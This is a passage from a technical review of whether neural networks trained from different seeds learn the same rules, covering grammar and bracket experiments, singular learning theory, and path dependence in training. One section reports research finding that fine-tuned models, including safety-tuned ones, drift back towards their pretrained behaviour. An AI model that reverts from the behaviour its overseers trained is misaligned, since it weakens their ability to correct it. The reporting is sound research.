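| Fehlauer and colleagues | Pythia seeds | behaviour on common words, more so in larger models | behaviour on rare words |
| McCann | seeds of a toy transformer and of Pythia | representation in the residual stream, after rotation | how much each component matters (toy transformer) |
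| Bali and colleagues | seeds of small GPT-type models | implementation in early and late layers | implementation in middle layers |
| Nandan and colleagues | seeds of GPT-2 small | implementation in about 6% of neurons | the remaining neurons |
| Rivière and Trott | seeds of the smallest Pythia model | when the key head develops | which layer it is in |
| He and colleagues | 30 recurrent networks | behaviour on the whole task | number of units that carry the answer |

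The evidence that separately trained networks converge is strongest for their behaviour and representations, and within representations it is strongest for the relations between inputs. Implementation varies from seed to seed, by an amount that depends on the layer, the optimiser and the threshold. There is the least direct evidence about whether networks learn the same algorithm, which matters most for control. Two networks may represent the same inputs as similar but use different algorithms, or use the same algorithm with the relevant head in different layers.

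More behavioural testing won't always fill this gap. He and colleagues built a recurrent network and a simple feed-forward chain whose outputs, at a chosen delay, depend on the input in exactly the same way. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can never distinguish the two. Recording one interior unit as well distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. For language models, the closest thing to a test of the algorithm is inserting words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", because this distinguishes a head that finds the adjective from one that looks at the previous word. Running that test on all the Pythia seeds would show whether the heads in layer 3 and layer 4 do the same thing.

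## When several rules fit the training data, what decides which one is learned?

To study which rule a network learns when several fit the training data equally well, researchers first choose two rules, then train networks from many random seeds on examples where both rules give the same answer. They then test the networks on out-of-distribution (OOD) examples where the rules always disagree.

The design comes from a debate about how children learn language. English-speaking children form questions by a rule that depends on sentence structure, although they have probably heard very few sentences that exclude a simpler rule based on word order. From this, the linguist Noam Chomsky concluded that people have an inborn bias towards structure (DuSell and Cotterell, *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, 2025). With a neural network, an experimenter can control every sentence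 it receives and then train it again from a new random start.

### Moving the right verb

English speakers turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question by moving "does", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, to the front: "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" This rule is hierarchical because it depends on which words belong to which clause. A linear rule that moves the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" But for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", both rules give "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" because the main clause's auxiliary is also the first one.

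In the singing example, a relative clause interrupts the main clause, a structure linguists call centre embedding. In the dogs example, the relative clause follows the main clause, so the sentence is right-branching.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on questions that fit both rules. One version of the training data contained only these questions. The other two added declarative sentences for the network to copy, which were right-branching in one version and centre-embedded in the other. Copying a sentence doesn't involve moving a verb, so the data could include centre embedding without including a question on which the rules disagree. They trained networks from 50 random seeds on each version.

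Every network scored 100% on ordinary test questions. On the out-of-distribution questions, no network showed that it had learned the hierarchical rule unless its training data contained centre-embedded sentences. When all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, most networks learned it.

Copying probably matters because the networks learned to predict every word in the sequence, including the declarative sentence. To predict "does" rather than "do" after "My unicorn who doesn't sing", a network must keep track of "unicorn" across a clause of variable length. Qin and colleagues argue that a tree-like encoding does this more efficiently than one based on nearby words. The copied sentences therefore carry evidence of structure. However, a network could track structure while copying and still move the first auxiliary in questions, so both rules still fit the question data equally well.

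The second grammar task, tense inflection, is a cleaner test. The network changes sentences such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" to the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("smiles"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("smile"). In each training sentence, the two nouns are both singular or both plural, so the rules give the same verb. They also agree on centre-embedded sentences such as "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here", so the task itself can include them.

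Qin and colleagues varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95% while keeping the total number of examples fixed. At 5%, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching out-of-distribution sentences, where the nearest noun misled them. By 50%, most seeds succeeded on both right-branching and centre-embedded out-of-distribution sentences. The mix of examples changed which rule the networks learned, even though no training example at any share penalised the linear rule.

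### A small dose can have the opposite effect

On the question task, adding a few centre-embedded sentences to the training data led networks to learn the linear rule, even though a developer might add them to encourage the hierarchical one. Networks that copied only right-branching sentences scored about 25% on OOD questions, the level of random guessing, so they had learned neither rule. When 1% of the copied sentences were centre-embedded, the networks consistently scored 0%, which means they followed the linear rule.

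Qin and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the data, which they measure by the number of different syntax trees. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have different words but the same tree. Right-branching sentences in this artificial language have little variety, so a network can memorise their patterns. A few centre-embedded sentences add enough variety to favour a general rule over memorisation, but they are too few to make that rule hierarchical.

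They tested the effect of diversity separately, using copied sentences that were all centre-embedded. With fewer than five different trees, training was stable but the networks learned no general rule. With 5 to 20 trees, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Networks that had copied sentences with only one tree applied the hierarchical rule to out-of-distribution sentences with similar trees and guessed on the rest. The same three stages appeared when 99% of the copied sentences were right-branching, except that the most diverse data led to the linear rule. In these experiments, diversity determined whether a network learned a general rule, and the share of centre embedding determined which rule it learned.

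### Runs that split or never settle

Mixed data gave less predictable results. When 10% of the copied sentences were right-branching and the rest centre-embedded, some runs ended near 100% on the OOD questions and others near 0%, although only the seed differed. In other runs, OOD accuracy kept swinging even though training loss and ordinary accuracy were steady.

To measure these swings, Qin and colleagues recorded OOD accuracy every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes:

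TV = (1/|*T*|) Σ |Acc*ₜ* − Acc*ₜ*₋₁|,

where TV stands for total variation, Acc*ₜ* is the accuracy at checkpoint *t*, and |*T*| is the number of checkpoints. Their runs lasted 300,000 steps, or about 150 checkpoints. A run that climbs from 0% to 100% once and stays there has a total variation of 1/150, or about 0.007. A run that jumps between 30% and 70% at every checkpoint has a total variation of 0.4. The measure ignores the level of accuracy, so a run that stays at 50% throughout scores zero.

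In the mixing experiments, every stable run ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy. A run that ended at, say, 60% was unstable and might have scored 20% or 90% a few thousand steps earlier, so its final score isn't evidence that the network had settled on a blend of the two rules. Researchers who compare seeds only at the last checkpoint can mistake these fluctuations for lasting differences between networks.

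### Counting brackets or nesting them

The data mix isn't the only influence. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, kept the mix fixed and varied the network. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Under the Equal-Count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The Nested rule also requires the brackets to pair up properly, so that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point from left to right. If *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* symbols of a string of length *n*, the rules are:

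- Equal-Count: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*).
- Nested: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*), and *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j*.

The string `())(` satisfies Equal-Count because it has two brackets of each kind, but it doesn't satisfy Nested because its first three symbols contain two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. The training data contained only strings that satisfied both rules or neither. All the out-of-distribution strings satisfied Equal-Count but not Nested, so a network that followed Nested perfectly would score 100% on them and one that followed Equal-Count would score 0%.

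The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay. For each of the 18 combinations, Li and colleagues trained 15 networks, using five sets of starting weights and three orders of the data. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. The number of heads made no significant difference to the rule, but depth and weight decay did:

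| Layers | Without weight decay | Effect of adding weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 30 networks judged OOD strings by the first symbol; the rest followed Equal-Count | all followed Equal-Count |
| 2 | most leaned towards Nested | a stronger lean towards Nested |
| 3 | results varied widely | a shift towards Equal-Count |

Weight decay is often described as a push towards simpler solutions. If so, which rule is simpler here depends on the network's depth. A simple rule may also be the wrong one, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) illustrates with graphs. Suppose that in every positive training example two marked points lie opposite each other on a single ring, and in every negative example they lie on separate rings. A network could learn to check whether the points are opposite, but checking only whether they are connected is simpler. The simpler rule works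 on all the training examples but fails on a ring where the points are side by side.

The 18 networks that classified OOD strings by their first symbol show that a test built around two rules can miss a third. They labeled an OOD string true if it began with an opening bracket, a rule nobody had planned for. Their OOD accuracy was about 55%, which could be mistaken for a mixture of Nested and Equal-Count. Li and colleagues identified the rule only by comparing the networks' answers string by string. The networks can't have relied on it for ordinary strings, where it mislabels half of the false examples. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

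Chance mattered too. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data shifted OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points in extreme cases, and the two sources of randomness had similar effects overall.

Li and colleagues see their results as evidence that rule-following is all or nothing, but the bracket data support this less clearly than the grammar data do. Of the 90 two-layer networks, only 15 scored 90% or more and about 2% scored below 20%, so the large majority were in between. High scores are also ambiguous. The Nested answer to every OOD string is "false", so a network that tends to call unfamiliar strings false would score high even if it hadn't learned Nested.

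### What the attention heads predicted

Li and colleagues also asked whether a network's internal activity on ordinary strings could reveal its rule before they tested it on OOD strings. At the end of each string, where the network gives its answer, some heads separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. The researchers counted a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds of position.

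Among the 180 two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the OOD strings. But about a third of the networks that scored above 50% had no such head.

In Li and colleagues' tests, inspecting a network's heads predicted whether it was Nested better than knowing its depth, width and weight decay only when the combination of depth and weight decay was new to the predictors. They measured how often each method would rank a randomly chosen Nested network above a randomly chosen network that wasn't Nested, which guessing would do half the time. On networks held out at random, the heads were right 85% of the time and the settings 95%. On networks with a new combination of depth and weight decay, the heads were right 73% of the time and the settings 54%.

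It can also help when networks are trained the same way. Li and colleagues used the method of Qin and colleagues to train 79 networks on the question task, varying essentially only the seed. Ranking the networks by their heads that attended to the main auxiliary in ordinary sentences was correct 76% of the time, which is useful but far from reliable.

The heads that predicted a rule didn't necessarily implement it. When Li and colleagues forced the heads in the bracket networks to spread their attention evenly, some networks became less hierarchical, as expected. But others became more hierarchical, so their heads had been hindering the rule they predicted. This reversal appeared only when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on OOD strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, removing the attention patterns tended to reduce OOD accuracy for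 both main types of hierarchical head. In the question networks, disabling the predictive heads changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Disabling attention patterns in the bracket networks also reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average. A researcher who tested only ordinary strings would have concluded that these patterns hardly mattered.

### A correct first word is weak evidence of a rule

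OOD scores are only indirect evidence of what a network computes, and they depend on how much of the output the researcher checks. DuSell and Cotterell trained a standard transformer on question formation. Its scores favoured the hierarchical rule when they checked only the first word, and the linear rule when they checked the whole question. The transformer evidently often chose the right auxiliary but then got the rest of the question wrong.

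Li and colleagues scored their 79 networks on the probability of the correct first auxiliary. Qin and colleagues may have used a similar test, since the 25% guessing level they report would fit a choice among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't". A network with a perfect score on such a test reliably finds the main auxiliary but may not have learned the whole rule for forming questions.

DuSell and Cotterell also show that changing the architecture can change which rule is learned while the data stay ambiguous. They gave transformers a differentiable stack, a form of memory suited to tracking unfinished clauses. The best version produced the whole question correctly 32% of the time, compared with a typical 0% in earlier work. On a version of tense inflection, however, every transformer still tended towards the linear rule, with or without a stack. The averages come from only five runs per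 architecture, but the difference between tasks suggests that no architecture favours hierarchical rules on every dataset.

### When the data decide and when the seed decides

The question experiments used the same architecture and training procedure throughout, so their results can be compared by data mix alone:

| Sentences to copy | Result across seeds |
|---|---|
| all right-branching | near guessing, neither rule |
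| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | all linear |
| 10% right-branching, 90% centre-embedded | some linear, some hierarchical, some unstable |
| all centre-embedded, 5–20 syntax trees | many unstable |
| all centre-embedded, 50 or more syntax trees | reliably hierarchical |

Networks converged on the linear rule when trained on the mix with 1% centre embedding, and on the hierarchical rule when trained on diverse, fully centre-embedded data. With the 10% mix, they didn't converge. Agreement across seeds therefore depends partly on the dataset, which a researcher who used only one of these datasets would have missed. In the bracket experiments, it also depended on depth and weight decay. Li and colleagues never varied the mix of strings, so their study can't show whether reweighting bracket data would let a developer choose the rule.

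A simple model shows how data statistics can make an outcome almost certain. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026), each example has a label and two cues. One cue is the intended one and the other is a shortcut, and all three take the value +1 or −1. Let γ be the average product of the label and the intended cue, and ρ the average product of the label and the shortcut. A rule that copies the shortcut is then wrong on a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of examples, and a rule that copies the intended cue is wrong on (1 − γ)/2. If ρ is larger than γ by Δ, the shortcut makes fewer errors on average. A learner that picks whichever rule makes fewer errors on *n* random examples will choose the shortcut with probability

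P(shortcut) ≥ 1 − exp(−*n*Δ²/8).

With Δ = 0.1, this probability is at least 71% for 1,000 examples and more than 99.999% for 10,000. With Δ = 0.01, the guaranteed minimum is only about 12% even for 10,000 examples, so the result may depend on which examples the learner receives. This resembles the grammar results, where outcomes were predictable for lopsided data and uncertain for some mixtures. But it is only an analogy, because the model's randomness comes from sampling examples, not from the seed. The model also assumes that one rule fits the data better, so it doesn't explain a preference between rules with equal loss.

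### Larger models and natural data

The grammar and bracket networks were tiny by current standards. The question networks had about 19 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 70 words. Natural text also contains many sentences that fit only one of the two grammar rules, so the two rules rarely fit a language model's training data equally well when the corpus is large.

Training data similarly influences what pretrained image models learn, at a somewhat larger scale. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained models to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same. In one dataset, the objects either matched in colour, texture and shape or differed in all three, so a model could succeed by comparing any of these features. A vision transformer with 86 million parameters, already trained on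 400 million captioned images, learned to rely mostly on colour and texture. It called objects with the same colour and texture but different shapes "the same" 89% of the time. The same pretrained model, trained on grey silhouettes instead, did so only 2% of the time.

Different seeds mostly gave similar results in these image experiments. The exceptions were two combinations of model and dataset that otherwise generalised unusually well to new kinds of object. In one, one seed in five did much worse than the rest on unfamiliar objects, and in the other, two in five did.

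Models with billions of parameters can also vary with the training seed. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares speech recognition models that began with the same weights. Across six seeds, word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on familiar recordings but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. At 8 billion parameters, the differences across three seeds were up to 0.06 points on familiar recordings and 2.66 points on the others. Greater size therefore doesn't by itself remove seed differences that ordinary tests miss. However, these results don't show that the models learned different rules, since a single rule applied with varying success could also produce such a spread.

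On natural text, the effect of targeted evidence looks much weaker than in the artificial languages. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used a parser to filter out English Wikipedia sentences that favoured the hierarchical rule for verb agreement. They trained GPT-2 small models from scratch on 50 million tokens of the remaining text, then continued training on more text of the same kind. These models chose the correct verb form in 56.0% of test pairs, where chance is 50%. When half of the sentences in the first stage carried evidence for the hierarchical rule, models scored only 61.5%. The test came after the second stage, so it measured only the effect that remained, which may have been larger earlier. Each figure is an average of three seeds.

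Large differences between seeds may also be uncommon in ordinary grammar learning. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds for each of 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and model configuration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed had a median of 0.020 and was about 0.16 or more in one combination in ten. The scale compresses differences near or below chance, so it may understate disagreement on phenomena the models hadn't learned. Three seeds per combination are also too few to reveal a rare outcome.

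## Does the course of training matter, or only the data and the architecture?

The grammar and bracket experiments compared finished networks, so they leave open how much depends on what happens during training. On one account, path dependence might be low because training behaves like a random draw from a probability distribution over solutions, and the architecture and data fix that distribution before training begins. On the opposing account, early training has lasting effects on the network, so a developer would have to consider the first few thousand steps as well as the overall content of the data.

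### Training as a random draw

Suppose a researcher fills a network with random weights, checks whether it gets every training example right, discards it if it doesn't, and starts again. The networks that pass are draws from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution that remains once the data have ruled out every function that doesn't fit. Let P(*f*) be the probability that random weights compute the function *f*, and P(*S*) the probability that they compute any function that fits the training set *S*. For a function that fits, the posterior probability is

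P(*f* | *S*) = P(*f*) / P(*S*),

and for every other function it is zero. Nothing in the formula refers to a step size or a starting point, and the order of the examples can't matter, because a function that fits them in one order fits them in any other.

Guessing is too slow for all but tiny datasets, but gradient descent might find the same functions with the same frequencies. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual training on random batches.) They trained a network with two hidden layers to classify 10,000 images of handwritten digits as odd or even. They repeated this a million times from different random weights, stopping each run as soon as the network made no training errors. They also drew a million samples from an approximation to the posterior that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

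Two networks counted as having learned the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers, yet the same few tens of them made up 90% of the probability in both samples. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for the posterior. Changing the optimiser made slight but measurable differences.

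This is strong evidence about behaviour on familiar inputs but much weaker evidence about mechanisms, because a "function" here is just a list of answers to 100 ordinary test images. A Nested network and an Equal-Count network from the bracket experiments would give the same answers on ordinary strings, so this method would count them as one function.

### The room around a solution

Comparing mechanisms that behave alike requires a measure based on the weights. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory provides one, the local learning coefficient (LLC). Randomly chosen weights are more likely to implement a solution if many settings of the weights do. The LLC measures how fast the volume of suitable weights shrinks as the required fit gets closer.

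Take a solution *w*\* and collect all the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of its own. Let vol(ε) be the volume they fill, with likelier weights counting for more. Now halve ε and see how much the volume shrinks. The LLC is the number of times the volume halves for each halving of ε, in the limit of very small ε:

λ(*w*\*) = −lim log₂[ vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ], as ε → 0.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers a network with one weight and a loss of *w*². The loss stays below ε as long as *w* lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. This length is proportional to ε^(1/2), and λ is the exponent, 1/2. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet explained to Filan that each further weight that affects the loss in this way adds another half. If the loss around a solution looks like a sum of ten squares, the LLC is 5. If two of the ten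 weights can vary without affecting the loss, eight squares remain and the LLC is 4.

A solution with a lower LLC has more slack and is simpler in that sense. The LLC can be much lower than the number of weights suggests. Levine's second example has two weights and a loss of *a*²*b*², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. Its λ is still 1/2, whereas a loss of *a*² + *b*² would give 1.

### Simplicity against fit

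The posterior trades this kind of simplicity against accuracy. Let A and B be two solutions with average losses *L*_A and *L*_B per training sample. Each sample multiplies a solution's posterior weight by e^(−*L*) on average, so *n* samples multiply it by e^(−*nL*). With *n* samples, the posterior can also tell apart losses that differ by about 1/*n*, so only weights within about 1/*n* of the best loss still count. Their volume is proportional to (1/*n*)^λ. Multiplying the two factors, taking natural logarithms and subtracting B from A gives the formula that Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use to compare solutions:

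log [P(A) / P(B)] ≈ *n*(*L*_B − *L*_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log *n*.

Suppose *n* is 1,000,000, so log *n* is about 13.8. If the losses are equal and A's LLC is lower by 2, the log odds in favour of A are 2 × 13.8 ≈ 27.6, or about a trillion to one. If the LLCs stay the same but B's loss is lower by just 0.0001 per sample, the log odds fall by 100 to −72.4, or more than 10³¹ to one against A, the simpler solution.

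The loss term grows in proportion to *n*, while the simplicity term grows only with its logarithm. The same two solutions can therefore change places as the data accumulate:

| Samples | Simplicity term (for A) | Loss term (for B) | Posterior prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 1 | A |
| 250,000 | 24.9 | 25 | neither |
| 1,000,000 | 27.6 | 100 | B |

A Bayesian learner can thus pass through stages, holding a crude solution for a while and then switching to a more complex and accurate one. The stages depend on how much data the learner has seen, and its earlier preferences don't influence the later ones.

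A developer may need only a few examples to change which mechanism is favoured. Suppose A and B fit a million examples equally well and A is simpler by the same margin of 2. The developer then adds examples where B gives the right answer a probability of 90% and A gives it 10%. Each adds log 9, or about 2.2, in favour of B, so thirteen of them outweigh A's advantage in simplicity. Examples that both fit equally well can matter too, because any change in the data can change the LLCs, and Wang and Murfet use this to select training data.

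The estimate of thirteen examples in a million is almost certainly too optimistic. In the Wikipedia experiments of Yamaguchi and colleagues, even a large share of such evidence had only a weak lasting effect. One likely reason is that the formula compares only two solutions, A and B. A large network could also keep A and memorise the thirteen examples as exceptions, which would raise its LLC somewhat, but perhaps by less than switching to B.

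The formula also omits terms that become negligible only when *n* is very large. Murfet told Filan that one such term, which depends on how likely the weights were before training, was large enough to matter in his own experiments on a toy model. LLCs are also difficult to measure, and small errors matter. At a million samples, an error of 1 in the gap between two LLCs changes the predicted odds by a factor of a million. The standard method adds noise to the weights around a solution and records how much the loss rises. Its values are known to be accurate for networks without nonlinearities, up to 100 million parameters, because mathematicians have worked out the correct values for those networks. For language models, nobody knows whether the absolute values are right, and Murfet trusts changes over training more.

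### From the posterior to gradient descent

The formula describes a Bayesian learner. Gradient descent may behave like one, but Wang and Murfet acknowledge that this is a hypothesis, and Levine calls it a central open question. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its link to the stages of ordinary training is conjectural.

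The main theoretical argument for the link is based on noise. The gradient on a batch differs a little from the gradient on the whole dataset, so training adds noise to the weights as it reduces the loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which training with this noise eventually samples weights from a tempered posterior, a posterior in which the data has more or less influence than usual. The conditions are that the steps are small, each batch is a small part of the dataset, and the noise changes only slowly as the weights change.

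Training runs may all be too short for the weights to follow the posterior. The loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each valley, or basin, holds one kind of solution. The weights follow the posterior only after a run has moved between basins often enough that its starting point no longer matters. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that training real networks probably does not sample from the posterior. Even a training method with noise designed for this purpose would need unrealistically many steps. They propose a weaker claim about which basin a run ends in.

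*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) states the difficulty mathematically. Without noise, a run stays in the first valley it reaches, but with even slight noise and unlimited time, it visits every valley. The result therefore depends on whether the noise goes to zero before or after the training time goes to infinity. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue in *Almost Bayesian* that, with reasonable training settings, the weights settle into something like a tempered posterior over the region that the run can reach. If they are right, the course of training can determine the region, and the posterior can still describe what happens inside it.

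Researchers have also compared gradient descent directly with random sampling to test the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more space than those that don't. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that making networks wider improved those trained by gradient descent but had little effect on randomly sampled ones. Gradient descent must therefore add a bias of its own. Because Peleg and Hein found the sampled networks by random guessing, they could use training sets of at most 32 examples.

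Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 examples with a cleverer form of sampling. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and ran a random walk that avoids the kinds of network it has already visited often. This let them estimate how many weight settings fit all the training data at each level of test accuracy. For their basic network, with about 76,000 weights, the commonest accuracy among these settings compares with full-batch gradient descent as follows:

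| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the data grow. The gap does shrink in percentage points, but both methods make fewer errors with more data. With 30 training images of digits, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as those trained by gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So it isn't clear that the two methods would perform equally well with realistic amounts of data.

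The answer may depend on the architecture. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a deep network. They proved that the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide relative to its depth and holds when it is deep relative to its width.

A gap between gradient descent and the posterior doesn't yet show that history matters, because an optimiser could be biased towards certain solutions in the same way on every run, whatever the network had learned before. Differences between seeds don't settle the question either. Levine describes networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group using some of the group's irreducible representations (basic ways of writing its elements as matrices). The choice of representations varies from seed to seed, but random draws from a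 posterior would vary in the same way if several choices fit equally well and had similar LLCs. Showing that history matters therefore requires experiments that manipulate the training history.

### Runs forked from one checkpoint

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained an image network for a number of steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with different random batches. They counted the copies as having reached the same minimum if the error barrier between their final weights was below two percentage points.

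Copies made at the start of training ended in different minima in all but the smallest network. For ResNet-20, a standard network for small photographs, copies made after 2,000 steps, about 3% of training, ended in the same minimum. For a larger network trained on the ImageNet collection, this happened only when the copies were made about a fifth of the way through. After that point, the noise of training no longer changed which minimum a run reached. This counts against the idea that ordinary runs wander until their early training no longer affects where they end.

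Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues later showed in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) that two independently trained networks, if wide enough, could have no loss barrier between them once the neurons of one were reordered to match the other. So part of what a run settles in the first few per cent of training is only which of many interchangeable copies of the same solution it will reach.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues compared language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, with different random seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models fell into clusters, each in its own valley of the loss, with barriers of higher loss between clusters but not within them. On unfamiliar sentences, one cluster ignored word order and another relied on cues from syntax. In this case the valleys corresponded to different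 rules, so the valley a run settles into early in training matters for controlling which rule the model learns.

Even so, forked runs refute only the strong version of the posterior account. The weaker version might still be true. It requires the share of runs that enter each valley to match that valley's posterior probability, and forking a run can't test that.

### Early training that leaves a mark

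A more direct test varies the early training and keeps the later training the same. Alessandro Achille and colleagues did this in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), inspired by animals that never see normally if something blocks their vision early in life. They trained networks on blurred photographs, then on sharp ones for another 160 passes through the data. Networks trained only on sharp photographs had a final test error of about 6%, compared with about 18% for networks that started with 140 passes on blurred ones. The damage was already clear when the blur lasted for around 40 passes. Starting with upside-down photographs did no such harm, so only some kinds of early training have lasting effects.

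A posterior based on the sharp photographs alone would be the same for every network. Including the blurred ones wouldn't explain the deficit either, since a network of this size could learn to handle both kinds. The deficit persisted in the weights even though nothing in the final loss favored it. These were small image networks, but Michael Kleinman and colleagues reported in 2023 that critical periods emerge even in deep networks without nonlinearities, where they depend on the network's depth and the structure of the data.

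In language models, the nearest equivalent is ossification, in which pretraining seems to harden a model's weights so that it learns less well from later data. Danny Hernandez and colleagues described it in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021). They pretrained models on text, trained them further on computer code, and compared them with models of the same size trained only on the code. When code was scarce, pretraining helped as much as having more code would have, and making the model ten times larger multiplied that benefit, measured in extra code, by about 2.4. But when small models had plenty of code, the pretrained ones ended up performing worse.

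Jacob Springer and colleagues found a similar harm in 2025, in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. A one-billion-parameter model did over 2% worse after instruction training when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion. They argue that long pretraining makes the weights more sensitive, so later changes do more damage. This is almost the opposite of hardening. Both studies show that earlier training can limit what later training achieves, but they measured performance, and neither shows that an old mechanism survived.

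### Fine-tuned models that return

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). In one experiment, the researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews and then on negative ones. The models' output quickly became less positive, then changed more slowly as it neared the pretrained level. The initial drop was faster in models trained on a larger number of positive reviews. The pattern was similar with safe and unsafe answers to questions. It was stronger in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and after longer pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

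The researchers call this elasticity and explain it by comparing a model to a compressed file of its training data. When new training disturbs the file, each dataset's loss is inversely proportional to its size, so small datasets lose more than large ones. Part of the result may have a more ordinary explanation, since a model that has moved further from its starting point also has more change to lose.

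Elasticity shows that old data keep their influence, which both accounts allow, but not that the influence depends on when the data came. A Bayesian learner that counted all the data it had ever seen would be elastic too. Suppose the pretrained behaviour has a loss advantage of one ten-millionth per token over 2 trillion tokens. That adds 200,000 to the log odds in its favour, so 10,000 fine-tuning examples would have to contribute 20 each to cancel it.

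### One picture from two kinds of search

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that networks with the same output can differ greatly inside, depending on the search that produced them. Their examples came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing a colour for every position. Visitors picked the pictures they liked, and the program randomly changed the networks behind them to produce the next generation.

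The researchers took an evolved network that draws a skull, rewrote it in ordinary layers, and used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout to draw the same picture. The two pictures were practically identical. But when the researchers mapped each neuron's activity across the picture, the evolved network showed recognisable, symmetrical parts, while the trained one showed a jumble. Changing single weights in the evolved network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the whole picture.

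They call the second kind of structure a fractured entangled representation, because it splits one concept into unconnected pieces and mixes unrelated concepts together. They conjecture that large models trained by gradient descent have the same defect.

The contrast is striking, but sceptics have good replies. The two searches differed in much more than their route. The evolved network began small and grew, and people steered it through many intermediate pictures, so it was in effect shaped by a series of related images. The other network was trained on a single skull image, which gave it no information about mouths opening. Visitors may also have favoured networks whose pictures changed in sensible ways, and the researchers picked examples from the survivors. Changing weights one at a time also can't reveal orderly changes that require adjusting many weights together.

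The two networks differ inside, but the experiment doesn't show that what gradient descent learns depends on the course of training. Tidy solutions may fill only a tiny part of the weight space, in which case a posterior over the weights would also favour fractured ones. A fairer test would train both networks by gradient descent, one on the sequence of intermediate pictures that led to the evolved skull and the other on the final skull alone, and check whether the first came out tidier.

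### Observations that would separate the accounts

The most direct test would take networks that already follow rule A and others that already follow rule B, as shown by an OOD test, and train them all on one dataset that fits both rules. The step size should stay constant, because networks stop changing as it shrinks to zero. If the posterior account is right, the share of networks following A should approach the same value in both groups, equal to the share among networks trained from scratch on the same data. If the effects of earlier training persist, each group should keep its rule. Mutlu used part of this design in an experiment with opposite task orders and found lasting differences, but compared representations rather than rules.

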